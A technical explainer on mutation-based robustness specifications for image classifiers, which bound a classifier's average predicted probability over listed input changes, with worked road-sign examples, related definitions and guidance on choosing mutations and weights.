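# Mutation-based robustness specifications: requiring a classifier's average predicted probability to stay within a bound over known input changes

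## Classifiers, predicted probabilities and robustness requirements

A mutation-based robustness specification is a requirement on a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It limits the probability that the classifier gives a label, averaged over a listed set of changes to an input. The average for the correct label must not fall below a set minimum, or the average for a wrong label must not exceed a set maximum. Other names for this form of requirement in the literature include expected-softmax specification, average-case robustness and invariance constraint. The requirement is stricter than test-set accuracy, which doesn't measure what happens when an input changes, and looser than worst-case robustness, which allows no failure on any listed change.

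### From scores to probabilities

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks describes an image classifier as a mathematical function that takes the pixel intensities of an image, computes a probability for each possible class, and returns the class with the highest probability. Many applications keep only the label and discard the probabilities, but a mutation-based specification sets requirements on the probabilities themselves.

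A neural network does not produce them directly. Its last layer gives one real number per label, called a score or logit, which can be negative or arbitrarily large. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$ is

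$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a road-sign classifier with three labels scores a photo 5 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". Softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 156.8, to give probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (Bridle, 1989) modified the output layer of a pattern-recognition network so that it gave mathematically correct probability distributions. Softmax is now the usual last step of a neural classifier.

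The quantity $p(y \mid x)$ is the predictive probability of label $y$. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores above would not change it. The probabilities add up to one whatever the photo shows. Even a picture of a cat gets a full distribution over road signs, because the softmax assigns probability only to labels on the list.

### Calibration

A predicted probability of 0.947 can be read as "right about 95 times in 100" only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

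The networks of that time mostly failed this test. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this gap to the training loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing those probabilities closer to one. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network classified more images correctly even as its probabilities got worse.

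Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax. The developer fits this constant on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the scores in the road-sign example become 2.5, 1 and 0, and the probability of "stop" drops from 0.947 to 0.766. The label stays the same, but the photo no longer meets a minimum probability of 0.90, which it met before the correction. A requirement on predicted probabilities therefore has to be clear about whether it applies before or after any such correction.

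Modern classifiers are still often poorly calibrated, according to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which compared dozens of methods for correcting calibration in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. *CalArena* also distinguishes top-class calibration, which concerns only the largest probability in each prediction, from full calibration, which concerns the probability of every label. A ceiling limits the probability of a wrong label, which is usually not the largest probability, so top-class calibration gives no assurance about it.

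Calibration also depends on the population of inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the data for training, correction and testing all come from the same distribution. Darkened or rotated photos may come from a different one, so a classifier whose probabilities are trustworthy on ordinary photos can give untrustworthy probabilities on the altered versions.

### Specifications and benchmark scores

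The word "specification" comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that systems behave as intended. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys what specifications could look like for neural networks. It defines a formal specification as a mathematically rigorous description of desired behaviour that an algorithm can check. The check needs descriptions of the system, the environment it operates in, and the property it must have in that environment. It returns either "yes" with a proof or "no" with a counterexample. ISO's standard also allows for an inconclusive result, which is common in practice when the network is large.

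For a classifier, the system is the trained network, the environment is the set of inputs it can receive, and the property is a condition on its outputs. In ISO's example, the network correctly labels a photo as a car. The specification is a pass-or-fail requirement that every image made by rotating the photo by at most 5 degrees also gets the label "car".

A benchmark score, such as 97% accuracy on 10,000 test photos, measures how a classifier performed on those photos. Judging it a pass or a fail requires a passing mark, and using it to support a claim about other photos requires an assumption about where the other photos come from. A specification includes both. A draft ISO standard on statistical methods, ISO (2025), requires developers to specify the perturbations that the system should withstand, and to set the threshold before the assessment begins. Developers can still check a specification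 by testing, but the test now confirms or refutes a definite statement.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety estimates from testing depend on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same driving conditions. The estimate may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The paper adds that testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. A specification still depends on such assumptions, but whoever writes it has to state them explicitly.

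### Why perception resists full specification

The complete requirement for a program that sorts a list is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. No comparably short requirement exists for recognising a stop sign. Seshia and colleagues hold that when a network performs a perceptual task that mimics human perception, a formal specification of that task is very hard to write, "if not impossible". In a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asked, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The specification would have to define, in terms of pixel values, exactly those images in which a person would recognise a car, and if anyone could write it, there would be little need to train a network.

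One way around the problem is to specify the whole system that contains the classifier. For an automatic emergency brake, Seshia and colleagues require the moving vehicle to always keep a minimum distance from other objects. This requirement does not mention images or labels, and it helps separate important errors from harmless ones. Seshia's talk shows two kinds of misclassified image from tests of such a braking system, one irrelevant to the vehicle's safety and the other a real hazard. However, Seshia and colleagues say that the constraints they derive from the distance requirement guide the search for counterexamples but do not specify the network itself.

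The other way is to accept a partial specification. We can require a photo of a stop sign to keep its label when the light is a little dimmer, without defining what a stop sign is. To write this requirement, we need a photo that a person has labelled and a change that the person judges to be harmless. The requirement then compares the network's outputs on related inputs. Several of the properties in the 2018 survey take this form, including semantic invariance, which requires the same output for all inputs with equivalent meaning. The survey mentions average-case robustness only briefly, as a probabilistic property that one cannot judge from a single input and output.

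A partial specification must still state which inputs it covers, and Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, identifies this as a difference from traditional verification. Properties of ordinary programs usually begin with "for all", as in "for every integer the user enters, the program returns a positive integer." A learned model is meant to work on data that real-world phenomena produce, and a guarantee for arbitrary data is neither wanted nor possible. Wing therefore proposes to quantify over a restricted class of data distributions, and to state the assumptions about data as a separate item, D, next to the model M and the property P. For some vision tasks, D should include rotated or darkened images as well as images with arbitrary pixel changes. The right choice depends on the task, since a dent in the door should not affect a classifier that finds cars on the road but should affect one that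 inspects cars at the end of an assembly line.

Wing also sees a circularity in this. Whoever writes D has to make assumptions about unseen data, and these may be the same assumptions used to build the model. One of the remedies Wing suggests is to begin with a description small or simple enough for a person to inspect. A finite list of input changes, each with a stated weight, is about as easy to inspect as a description of data can be, but the requirement then covers only the changes on the list.

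### Adversarial examples

Most research on robustness has concentrated on a stricter requirement, worst-case robustness, which a classifier meets only if it labels an input correctly after every allowed change. A single counterexample is enough to show that the classifier fails, however rare or contrived the change. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) defines an adversarial example as an input similar to a given one that the classifier labels wrongly. Seshia's talk shows a street sign that a network labels "bird house" after a slight change to the image, and Wing cites graffiti that stops a classifier from recognising a stop sign. To find such inputs, an attacker typically sets a limit on the size of the change and searches within that limit for one that produces a wrong label.

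### The word "mutation"

In software testing, a mutation is a small change to a program, such as deleting a line or swapping two statements. In mutation testing, an engineer runs the program's tests on the altered version, called a mutant. For more than thirty years, engineers did this to evaluate the tests. If a mutant behaves differently from the original and still passes, the engineer concludes that the tests have a gap.

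In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues treated the same outcome as a property of the program. They defined mutational robustness as the fraction of random mutations to a program's code that leave its behaviour unchanged, as judged by its tests. Many mutants pass because the mutation doesn't affect the result. For instance, swapping the steps that sort the left and right halves in a common sorting algorithm changes only the order of the work. Across 22 programs, an average of 36.8% of mutants passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

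The term comes from biology, where mutational robustness is an organism's ability to keep its traits when its genes change. Environmental robustness is its ability to keep functioning when its surroundings change. A mutation-based specification for a classifier is closer to environmental robustness, because the input changes while the trained network stays the same. In a talk, Seshia also calls the altered image of the street sign a mutation, and asks whether such mutations can occur in practice in the network's environment.

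### The requirement in words

A mutation-based specification starts from a base input, the original photo, and its correct label. It also includes a mutation set, which lists the changes to the photo and weights each one by how much it should count. For a floor on the correct label, every mutation must be label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct label unchanged. The classifier produces a predictive probability for each mutated photo, and the weighted average of these is the expected predictive probability. The specification requires this average to be at least the floor for the correct label, or at most the ceiling for a wrong one.

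Suppose the base input is a photo of a stop sign, the mutation set contains 20 equally weighted changes, and the average probability of "stop" must be at least 0.90. The classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 on 19 of the mutated photos. On the other, it gives "stop" 0.05 and returns a different label. The average is (19 × 0.99 + 0.05) / 20 = 0.943, so the classifier meets the specification. It would fail a worst-case requirement over the same 20 changes because it mislabels one photo.

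## Writing the requirement as a formula

### The floor and the ceiling

Let $x$ be a base input with correct label $y$. The floor form of a mutation-based specification is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the mutation set with its weights, $m$ is a mutation drawn from $M$ according to those weights, and $m(x)$ is the mutated input. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, so the left side is the expected predictive probability. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the average shortfall from certainty that the developer accepts, and $1 - \varepsilon$ is the floor. For a finite list of $n$ mutations with weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that add up to one, the expected value is a weighted sum:

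$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, p(y \mid m_i(x)) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

In the stop-sign example, $n$ is 20, every $q_i$ is 1/20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.10. The sum is 0.943, which is above the floor of 0.90. If a mutation has a continuous parameter, such as a rotation angle of up to 5 degrees, an integral over that parameter replaces the sum.

The ceiling form concerns an unwanted label $u$ and a highest allowed average $\delta$:

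$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(u \mid m(x))\big] \le \delta$$

Suppose a photo shows a speed-limit sign, which the classifier must not call "stop", and the average probability of "stop" over the same 20 mutations has a ceiling of 0.05. If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.01 on 19 of the mutated photos and 0.61 on the other, the average is (19 × 0.01 + 0.61) / 20 = 0.04. The classifier passes, even though it labels one of the photos "stop".

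The ceiling needs a weaker condition on the mutations than the floor does. If a mutation covers the speed-limit sign with so much snow that nobody could read it, it is no longer fair to require the classifier to label it "speed limit". But "stop" is still wrong, so the mutation can stay in the set used for the ceiling.

Since the probabilities of all labels add up to one, a floor of $1 - \varepsilon$ on the correct label puts a ceiling of $\varepsilon$ on each wrong one. Ceilings on the wrong labels can also imply a floor on the correct one, depending on the number of labels. With three labels, ceilings of 0.05 on both wrong labels imply a floor of 0.90. With 40 labels, the same ceiling on each of the 39 wrong labels implies no floor, because the probabilities of the wrong labels could add up to one.

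If a specification only sets a floor for stop signs, a classifier that returns "stop" with probability one for every input passes it. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, count such a constant classifier as robust by definition, since its output doesn't depend on any change in the data. They want a robustness metric to be independent of how well the classifier does its task. A mutation-based specification combines robustness with task performance by design, because it refers to the correct label. Adding the ceiling on the speed-limit sign, or a floor on that sign's own label, rules out the constant classifier.

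### Which inputs the requirement covers

The formulas above are local, meaning that they cover one base input. A developer usually cares about many, and there are two common ways to extend the requirement. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of base inputs and their labels, which in practice is a labelled dataset. The dataset-wide version averages over the inputs as well as the mutations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \, \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

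The share-of-inputs version applies the floor to each input separately and requires all but a share $\rho$ of them to meet it:

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \rho$$

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls the dataset-wide average "total statistical robustness", but averages the share of unchanged labels instead of the mean probability.

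The dataset-wide average can stay above the floor even when the classifier fails completely on some inputs. Suppose a test set has 100 photos of stop signs. If the expected predictive probability is 0.96 on 99 of them and zero on the other, the average is 0.950, which is above 0.90. If six photos failed completely and the rest stayed at 0.96, the average would still be 0.902. If those six were the only photos taken at night, the classifier would pass despite failing on every night photo. The share-of-inputs version with $\rho$ = 0.05 allows one complete failure but not six, because with six only 94% of the photos meet the floor.

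Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use a share-of-inputs criterion of this kind. For each input, they tolerate violations on up to a share $t$ of the nearby inputs, and they allow some inputs to exceed that tolerance. They measure this allowance, $\rho$, from the best value the classifier could reach. If the classifier mislabels 3% of the unchanged inputs, the share of inputs with correct, stable labels cannot exceed 97%, however stable the classifier is. A criterion that ignores this limit would fail the classifier for ordinary inaccuracy.

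Instead of choosing one tolerance, Li and colleagues plot the result for all of them. Their cumulative robustness curve gives, for each $t$, the probability that a random input stays within the tolerance. The same curve works for predictive probabilities if we replace the share of violations with the average shortfall:

$$R(t) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[1 - \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x))\big] \le t\Big]$$

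For the test set with six complete failures, $R(t)$ is zero until $t$ reaches 0.04, jumps to 0.94, and stays there until $t$ = 1. The long flat stretch below one shows that some inputs fail completely. The share-of-inputs version of the requirement depends on the curve's height at $t = \varepsilon$, while the dataset-wide average equals the area under the curve, 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.902. This area can be large even when the curve never gets close to one, so the average hides the failures.

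Some published figures give the share of inputs that pass a strict test. In a case study of traffic signs, *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff and colleagues, 2021) counts an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly under every transformation that the property covers. It gives the example of a model with 86.5% robustness to rotations of up to 15 degrees. For each of the other 13.5% of images, the tester found at least one rotation that produced a wrong label, so the score doesn't measure how often a random rotation causes an error. The paper also defines robustness only over images that the model labels correctly before any rotation, so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing its scores with others.

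### Which quantity to average

The mean probability is one of several ways to turn 20 outputs into one number. The share classified correctly depends only on the predicted labels. The log loss of a prediction is $-\ln p(y \mid m(x))$, which is zero when the correct label has probability one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The minimum is the correct label's lowest probability across the mutated photos. In the running example, the mean probability is 0.943, the share correct is 0.95, the mean log loss is 0.159 and the minimum is 0.05.

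We can see how they differ by comparing the running example with three other classifiers on the same 20 photos. To compute the share correct, we assume that a classifier predicts the class whose probability is above one half.

| Probability of "stop" on the 20 photos | Mean probability | Share correct | Mean log loss | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on 19, 0.05 on one | 0.943 | 0.95 | 0.159 | 0.05 |
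| 0.99 on 19, 0.0001 on one | 0.941 | 0.95 | 0.470 | 0.0001 |
| 0.92 on all | 0.920 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 on all | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.598 | 0.55 |

The running example has the highest mean probability of the four classifiers, ahead of the one that gives 0.92 everywhere and makes no mistakes, because its high confidence on 19 photos offsets its failure on the twentieth. Log loss, the minimum and the share correct all rank these two the other way. But the share correct treats 0.92 and 0.55 the same, so it gives full credit to a classifier that is barely right on every photo. Carvalho and colleagues also criticize accuracy for discarding confidence by thresholding the predictions.

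The two classifiers with one failure give the failed photo probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001. The lower value barely changes the mean probability, because one photo can reduce it by at most 1/20, but it triples the mean log loss. Log loss therefore suits a developer who considers a confident error much worse than a hesitant one, though one photo can dominate the result. Log loss is also useful in training, because a low enough average guarantees that the mean probability meets the floor. The minimum probability depends on only one of the 20 photos and not on the mutation weights, so it fits a worst-case robustness requirement instead.

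Published work uses the term "average-case robustness" for different quantities. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) define it as the share of points around an input that the classifier labels consistently. In their example, the classifier correctly labels 99% of the points around one input and only 1% around another, yet a worst-case test treats both inputs as equally non-robust. They note that other researchers compute average-case robustness from the average loss over the neighbourhood, so two figures under that name may not be comparable.

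*RoMA* (2021), a method for measuring robustness, uses both labels and probabilities. It counts a random input as a failure only if the classifier gives it a wrong label with a confidence of at least a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the classifier has three labels. On the failed photo in the running example, the two wrong labels have a combined probability of 0.95. If each gets 0.475, the photo does not count as a failure and the score is 1.00. If "yield" gets 0.90, the photo counts as a failure and the score is 0.95. The expected predictive probability of "stop" is 0.943 in both cases, so a developer who cares which wrong label the classifier chose should add a ceiling.

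### Setting ε from the cost of errors

A tolerable $\varepsilon$ depends on what the system does with the probability. Suppose a car stops whenever the predicted probability $p$ of "stop" is at least $\tau$, and missing a stop sign is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly. If the probabilities are calibrated, stopping minimizes expected loss when $9p \ge 1 - p$, so $\tau$ should be 0.1.

The floor now limits how often the car misses the sign. Each miss is a mutated photo with a probability below 0.1, which falls short of 1 by more than 0.9. The weighted share of misses therefore can't exceed $\varepsilon / (1 - \tau)$, or $\varepsilon / 0.9$. To keep misses to 1%, the developer needs $\varepsilon$ = 0.009, a floor of 0.991. Each needless stop at a speed-limit sign contributes a probability of at least 0.1 to the average limited by the ceiling, so the weighted share of needless stops can't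 exceed $\delta / \tau$, or $10\delta$. Keeping these to 10% requires a ceiling of 0.01. In the running examples, the average of 0.943 is below this floor and the average of 0.04 is above this ceiling. A floor of 0.90 seemed reasonable only because it hadn't yet been tied to the consequences of errors. These limits on the shares hold whether or not the classifier is calibrated, but the choice of $\tau$ relies on calibration.

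Engineers have to derive the tolerable rate of misses from the system around the classifier. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, for which they limit failures per unit of time, from systems that respond to a demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, for which they limit the probability of failure per demand. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable risk levels according to how critical the system is. Each stop sign is a demand, and the car photographs it many times as it approaches. One bad frame would matter little if failures were independent, but snow on the sign appears in every frame, so for that mutation the failure rate per photo is close to the failure rate per sign. According to Zhao, how to rigorously derive a system's reliability from a model's robustness is an open research question.

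In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) call the $\varepsilon$ in their definition a "tunable knob" for trading the strength of the property against the computing effort needed to check it. This tradeoff is practical, but a developer who raises $\varepsilon$ because the check is slow accepts more errors for a reason unrelated to the harm those errors cause.

### Bayesian networks

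An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its parameters. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over them, the posterior, which training derives from the data. Write $\theta$ for a full setting of the parameters and $P$ for the posterior. Each $\theta$ drawn from $P$ is an ordinary network with its own prediction, and the Bayesian network's predictive probability is the average of these:

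$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

The floor therefore contains two averages, one over mutations and one over networks. Their order makes no difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[p(y \mid m(x), \theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x), \theta)\big]$$

This holds because probabilities lie between zero and one and the developer draws mutations and networks independently. With 20 mutations and 20 equally likely networks, the 400 numbers form a grid, and averaging by rows first or by columns first gives the same result.

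The averaging has to come after the softmax. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, stress taking the expectation of the softmax rather than of the scores, since that is how a Bayesian network makes its predictions. Suppose there are two labels and four networks. The correct label's score leads by 20 in one network and trails by 1 in the other three. The one extreme score raises the average lead to 4.25, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.986. The average of the four probabilities is only 0.45.

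A double average also doesn't show which entries in the grid are failures. If 380 of the 400 numbers are 0.99 and the other 20 are 0.05, the average is 0.943 wherever those 20 fall.

| Where the 20 failures fall | Expected predictive probability | Photos that the averaged prediction labels correctly | Networks that are right on all 20 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks fail on the same photo | 0.943 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
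| One network fails on every photo | 0.943 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Each network fails on a different photo | 0.943 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Reporting the average for each photo and each network, alongside the overall average, lets the developer distinguish two kinds of failure. If all the networks fail on the same photo, the Bayesian network is confidently wrong about that mutation, and the developer may need training data that contains it. If one network fails on every photo, the other 19 outweigh it, and the disagreement warns the developer that the model is uncertain.

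Researchers have checked floors and ceilings on the posterior average for real images, but over every small change to the input rather than on average over a mutation set. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a Bayesian neural network to tell speed-limit signs from warning signs. For one photo of a 50 km/h sign, they showed that the averaged probability of "speed limit" stays at or above 0.81 for every image whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 2/255 of the full range. They also tested a nonsense sign that belongs to neither class and showed that, for every image within the same distance of it, both labels' probabilities stay below a ceiling of 0.75, which means the network remains uncertain.

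### The general form of Berrada and colleagues

The floor, the ceiling and the Bayesian version all fit one template. Berrada and colleagues define a probabilistic specification as the condition

$$\forall p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0: \quad \psi(\phi(p_0)) \le 0$$

Here $p_0$ is a distribution over inputs and $\mathcal{P}_0$ is a set of such distributions. The network $\phi$ turns $p_0$ into a distribution over outputs, which are vectors of scores. The function $\psi$ turns that distribution into one number, and the network passes if the number is zero or less for every $p_0$ in $\mathcal{P}_0$. They developed an algorithm for proving conditions of this form.

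To write the floor in this template, let $\mathcal{P}_0$ contain a single distribution, that of the mutated input $m(x)$ when $m$ follows the mutation weights. If $z$ is the vector of scores, then

$$\psi = (1 - \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(z)_y\big]$$

For the stop sign, this is 0.90 − 0.943 = −0.043, so the classifier passes. For the ceiling, $\psi$ is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{softmax}(z)_u] - \delta$, which is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01 for the speed-limit sign.

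The template allows a set of distributions because the developer may not know the right one. Suppose the difficult stop-sign photo has a weight of 0.05, but snow might be twice as common as the developer thinks. At a weight of 0.10, with the other 19 photos sharing the rest equally, the average falls to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.896, and the classifier fails. A requirement covering every weight from 0 to 0.10 would detect this failure. Adding more distributions to $\mathcal{P}_0$ brings the requirement closer to a worst-case one. If $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains all possible weightings, including those that put the full weight on one mutation, the requirement becomes a lower bound on the lowest predicted probability.

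Berrada and colleagues use the set in this way for inputs that belong to none of the labels. They require the expected softmax probability of each label to stay below a threshold for every noise distribution in a class, since the exact distribution is usually unknown. With $K$ labels, the threshold must be at least $1/K$, because the probabilities add up to one.

Their example for robust classification appears to contain a sign error. For an input with label $i$, the paper prints the condition, for each label $j$, as

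$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i - \mathrm{softmax}(z)_j\big] \le 0$$

In their template a value of zero or less is a pass. Taken literally, the condition says that the correct label must never be more probable than any other. The road-sign classifier that gives "stop" 0.947 and "yield" 0.047 on a stop sign would score 0.900 and fail, although its answer is right. The version that Berrada and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same inequality. The condition under which the correct label wins is

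$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j - \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne i$$

which gives −0.900 for the same photo. A strict inequality would also exclude ties. The general definition and the expected-softmax ceiling are unaffected.

The corrected condition is weaker than a typical floor. With three labels, the correct one can have the highest average probability at 0.40 if the other two have 0.30 each. Any floor above 0.5 guarantees that the correct label has the highest average.

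### Two meanings of "probabilistic robustness"

The term "probabilistic robustness" has two established meanings, which differ in what is random. In most current work, the input is random. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing training methods, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that predictions remain correct under random perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". When a required share is added, this is the share-correct quantity from the table of four classifiers, on which the running example scores 0.95.

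Definitions vary even among papers that use random inputs. Zhao and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) both use the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A classifier that labels a stop sign "yield" in the original photo and in all 20 mutated ones scores 1.00 on that definition and 0 on the one in *PRBench*. Mangal and colleagues, who proposed probabilistic robustness as a new property in 2019, draw two inputs at random from the real-world distribution, given that the two are close together. They require that, with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the distance between the outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Their definition doesn't need a base input or a correct label.

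In the literature on Bayesian neural networks, the probability is taken over the network's parameters. In the published version of their certification paper, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025) define probabilistic robustness as the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output on every input in a given set. The requirement on each network is therefore worst-case. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) had earlier called the same quantity probabilistic safety in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, where they state that it assumes no distribution over the inputs.

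Suppose each network in the 400-number grid fails on a different photo. The averaged prediction is still right on all 20 photos, so robustness over random inputs is 1.00, but no single network is right on all 20, so robustness over random parameters is zero. Berrada and colleagues object to the parameter-based definition because a Bayesian network predicts with the average, so they consider it enough for the averaged prediction to be safe on each input. Wicker and colleagues use a separate term, decision robustness, for when the averaged prediction is right on every input in the set.

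The parameter-based quantity can still give a lower bound on the averaged output. Wicker and colleagues showed in 2020 that if outputs can't be negative, as with probabilities, and a share $P_{\text{safe}}$ of the networks gives an output above some positive value $a$ on every input in the set, then the averaged output is at least $a \times P_{\text{safe}}$ on each input. In the grid where one network fails on every photo, 95% of the networks give "stop" more than 0.98 on all 20 photos, so the averaged probability is at least 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 on every photo. This meets the floor of 0.90 for any mutation weights. In the two other grids, no network stays above 0.98 on all 20 photos, so the lower bound for that value of $a$ is zero, although the expected predictive probability under equal weights is 0.943.

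## Choosing the mutations and their weights

The formula leaves the mutation set $M$ open, and the same classifier can pass or fail depending on how a developer fills it in. It helps to build the set in a fixed order, and to finish before running the classifier on any mutated input:

1. Describe the conditions in which the classifier will work.
2. List the changes to the input that occur in those conditions.
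3. Fix the range of each change.
4. Confirm that the correct label survives across the whole range.
5. Assign the weights.
6. Decide which combinations of changes to include.
7. Freeze the list and give it a version number.

For the stop-sign classifier, the description might be "a forward-facing camera on a delivery van in one northern city, in every season, by day and night, with signs 10 to 60 metres away". The distances imply changes in the size of the sign, night implies darkness and sensor noise, winter implies snow and frost, and a moving van implies motion blur. The description also rules out some changes, such as a 180-degree rotation if no sign in the city hangs upside down.

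A list of mutations written from memory usually has gaps, so a checklist of hazards is a better starting point. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,470 ways in which light, air, objects, cameras or algorithms can cause problems for computer vision. They dropped the entries that a change to a single image can't represent, such as those about timing or the number of cameras, which left 954. They found that 45 of 50 ready-made image transformations matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. Several transformations often matched the same hazard, so they kept one per hazard and ended up with eight. A developer can also use the checklist to find conditions missing from the mutation set, by looking for hazards that no transformation represents.

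### Geometric changes

A geometric mutation moves pixels without changing their colours. As Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, write it, the pixel at position $(i, j)$ from the centre moves to

$$\begin{bmatrix} i' \\ j' \end{bmatrix} = A \begin{bmatrix} i \\ j \end{bmatrix} + b$$

The matrix $A$ rotates, scales or shears the image, and the vector $b$ shifts it. For a rotation by an angle $\alpha$, $b$ is zero and

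$$i' = i\cos\alpha - j\sin\alpha, \qquad j' = i\sin\alpha + j\cos\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ = 5 degrees, a pixel at (10, 0) moves to (9.96, 0.87). Images only have pixels at whole-number positions, so the software has to interpolate, and Yuan and colleagues note that different interpolation algorithms give different pixel values for the same rotation. To define the mutation completely, the developer therefore has to specify the angle, the interpolation algorithm and what fills the empty corners.

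The range of each geometric mutation should reflect the physical setting. A sign looks about six times as wide from 10 metres as from 60, so scaling between those distances should cover that range, and rotation should cover the tolerance of the camera mount. Some geometric changes preserve one label but not another, so a specification that covers several labels may need a different set of mutations for each. For example, mirroring a photo of a "no entry" sign doesn't change its meaning, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign.

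### Camera and weather corruptions

The simplest camera changes are arithmetic on pixel values. Brightness adds one number to every pixel, contrast multiplies every pixel by one number, and noise adds a different random number to each. Blur, fog and frost need more elaborate filters, and many developers take these from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It alters photos from the ImageNet collection with 19 types of corruption at five preset strengths each, which gives 95 mutations.

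ImageNet-C is convenient because its code is public and other classifiers' scores are available for comparison. But its purpose is to compare classifiers in general, so its list of corruptions and their strengths don't describe any particular place of use. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) points out that ImageNet-C also applies the same corruptions to every image. Real disturbances can differ from one input to the next.

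*LAION-C* (2025), a proposed successor to ImageNet-C, makes a different criticism, that the benchmark no longer tests how recent vision models handle unfamiliar input. These models train on huge collections of web images, which already contain ImageNet-C's types of corruption and probably all realistic ones. *LAION-C* replaces the old corruptions with six artificial ones and reports human performance on them from 11,400 laboratory trials with 19 people.

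This criticism matters less for a specification. If the van drives through fog, the list should include fog, whether or not the training data contained it. An artificial distortion that never occurs on the road should be left out, even if it separates good models from bad ones well. Whether the training data contained the listed changes does matter when someone uses a pass to predict robustness to unlisted changes, because robustness to familiar changes often doesn't carry over to new ones.

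### Changes learned from photographs

There is no short formula for snow on a sign, but a generative model can learn the change from examples. Such a model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Moving the vector in some direction changes the image, and GCert, the framework of Yuan and colleagues, defines a mutation as a move of this kind:

$$m(x) = G(z + d\,\hat{s})$$

Here $G$ is the generative model, $z$ is the latent vector of the base input $x$, $\hat{s}$ is a direction of length one, and $d$ is the strength of the change.

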